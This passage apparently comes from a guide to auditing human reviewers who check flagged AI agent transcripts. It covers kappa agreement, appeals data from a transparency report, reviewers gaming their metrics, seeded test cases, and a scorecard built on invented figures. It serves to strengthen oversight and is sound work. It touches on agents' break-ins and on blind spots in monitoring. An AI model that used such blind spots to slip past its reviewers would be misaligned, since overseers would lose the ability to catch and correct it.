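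Second readings show whether two reviewers reach the same answer without seeing each other's. Raw agreement is misleading when most cases are harmless. Two careful reviewers would agree on about 88.3% of the 774 top flags, if their mistakes were independent. Two people who dismissed the same share of flags at random would agree on 78.5%. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement expected by chance $p_e$:

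$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.883 - 0.785}{1 - 0.785} \approx 0.46$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

How much reviewers agree depends heavily on the question they are asked. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), ten people rated the same 50 suspected errors by a medical AI. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among more than two raters, was 0.28 on whether the decision contained an error and only 0.04 on whether it was unacceptable. In *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), two people who checked 60 records of AI agents reached a kappa of 0.97 on whether someone should have intervened.

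A few data-entry errors can change kappa a lot. In a later round of that study, one annotator pressed the wrong key three times in 60 cases. Correcting those entries raised the kappa between the annotator and an automated judge from 0.79 to 0.92.

Disagreements between reviewers are often more useful than the agreement score, which can be high even when reviewers make the same mistakes. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) compared an AI judge's verdicts with those of a person who couldn't see them. It traced the disagreement it found to the person misreading the instructions, and left out two cases marked "can't tell". If a developer's reviewers often misread the same rule, the developer should rewrite it. Leaving out uncertain cases makes agreement look better, so the developer should also report how many there were.

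Sometimes a developer learns later that a reviewer was wrong, as when a customer reports a break-in that the reviewer had dismissed. Such reports are the best evidence about individual cases, but they are a poor measure of how many bad transcripts reviewers dismiss in total. The assumed team dismisses about 60 a month. If one in 20 is later discovered, the developer will hear about three, probably the ones that did the most visible damage.

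### Appeals

Appeals can reveal the opposite mistake, a wrong flag that led to action against someone. Anthropic publishes counts of banned accounts, appeals and reversals. The figures below come from the July (2026) and January editions of its *Transparency Hub*, and the percentages are calculated from those figures.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
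| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans reversed on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Reversals as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |

The share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake, become more generous on appeal, or started banning different kinds of accounts. The counts don't show which. Some of the reversed bans may also date from the previous period. There were about 63,000 bans a day, so people probably reviewed few of them individually beforehand, and the figures measure the whole process more than the performance of human reviewers.

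People who appeal are not a random sample of those banned, so we cannot conclude that 10.6% of all bans were wrong. Someone who did nothing wrong and needs the account has a good reason to appeal, while a spammer may open another one. But some innocent people will not appeal either. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* notes that people may not know the procedure or may fear that complaining will count against them.

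If every reversal was correct and Anthropic reversed every wrong ban that was appealed, the total number of wrong bans depends on how many wrongly banned users appealed. If half did, there were 84,000 wrong bans, or 0.7% of all bans. If only one in 20 did, there were 840,000, or 7.4%. Checking a random sample of 400 unappealed bans would show which estimate is closer, because it would turn up one or two wrong bans in the first case and about 29 in the second. Appeals can't reveal cases that reviewers wrongly dismissed, because users have nothing to appeal when no action is taken against them.

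### When reviewers work to the score

Every measure in this section becomes less reliable once someone's pay depends on it. Reviewers will skim if managers reward speed, and leave cases open after finishing them if managers reward long reviews. A target for agreement encourages reviewers to discuss cases before giving readings that are supposed to be independent, and a target for few successful appeals encourages a company to make appealing harder.

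Seeds have the same weakness, because a reviewer whose bonus depends on them has a reason to look for signs of a test instead of signs of a break-in. Buser and colleagues report that some airports reward or penalise screeners for their TIP scores, and that screeners sometimes recognise the images because they look artificial. Riz à Porta and colleagues found little evidence that airport screeners were looking for signs of a test, since they detected 88% of the images and only about one in six had the kind of flaw that made detection easier.

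Testing can also harm the people it measures. TSA screeners complained that parts of their annual certification tests caused unnecessary anxiety and affected their performance. TSA officials said pass rates improved after the agency spread the tests over the year and allowed practice runs. For *Airport security contradictions* (2018), Bassetti spent two years observing security staff at an Italian airport and found that a change to threat image projection (TIP) had unforeseen effects that could increase workers' resistance.

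The developer can limit the harm by telling reviewers what it records and showing them their own results. Reviewers should be able to challenge a seed's official answer, because some will be wrong. Individual scores should lead to training, and only a long record should affect anyone's job. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that overriding a tool should not hurt a reviewer's career when managers also measure throughput. Low scores may mean that people are tired, so the developer should also look at the schedule. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers and training them to recognise fatigue. The screeners in Buser's study changed position about every 20 minutes.

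### A scorecard for one month

This scorecard covers four weeks of the invented example. All the readings are assumed, and the triggers are starting points that a developer should adjust according to how much harm a miss would cause.

| Measure | This month | What should trigger action |
|---|---|---|
| Bad seeds caught | 40 of 50 | 33 or fewer: give reviewers fewer flags per day and re-read dismissed flags about possible break-ins. 45 or more: replace the easiest seeds |
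| Harmless seeds upheld | 3 of 60, two of them only after the reviewer saw the flag | 8 or more: find out which reasons misled reviewers, and rewrite or remove them |
| Override rate | 88% of 3,096 flags | A change of five points: check the seed results and the mix of cases before blaming reviewers |
| Review time | Median of 9 minutes | More dismissals than usual in under 2 minutes: have someone outside the team read 20 of them |
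| Blind second readings | 44 of 50 agree | Three disagreements about the same rule: rewrite the rule |
| Unflagged transcripts | None of 344 bad | Any bad one: search the other unflagged transcripts for the same pattern |
| Dismissed cases that later proved bad | 1 | Any: reopen similar dismissals and check what the reviewer saw |
| Appeals by owners of flagged work | 30 against 380 upheld flags, of which 12 succeeded | Three successes for the same reason: correct the screen or the reviewers' instructions |

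The trigger of 33 bad seeds is a compromise between false alarms and missed drops in the catch rate. If the true rate is still 80%, chance alone will produce a result that low about once in 70 months. If the rate has dropped to 60%, the developer has an 84% chance of noticing within a month. A drop to 70% would usually go unnoticed at first, so the developer should also look at the total over several months.

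This month, the developer needs to act only on the dismissed case that later proved bad, and possibly on the appeals. It should reopen similar dismissals and, once the investigation is over, use the case as a seed. It should also read the 12 successful appeals to see whether any three have the same cause.

Looking at several measures together can help explain a problem. If reviewers catch fewer seeds and spend less time on each case, they probably have too many flags to review. If they catch fewer seeds but spend as long as before on each case, they may be facing a kind of misbehaviour they don't know how to recognise, and need training or a specialist. If they catch most of the seeds but several dismissed cases later prove bad, the seeds are probably too easy or of the wrong kind.

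If reviewers catch 33 or fewer seeds for a second month, despite having fewer flags to read, the developer should stop letting one person dismiss a possible break-in and require a second reader for those flags. If it doesn't have enough people for that, it should run fewer agents until it does.
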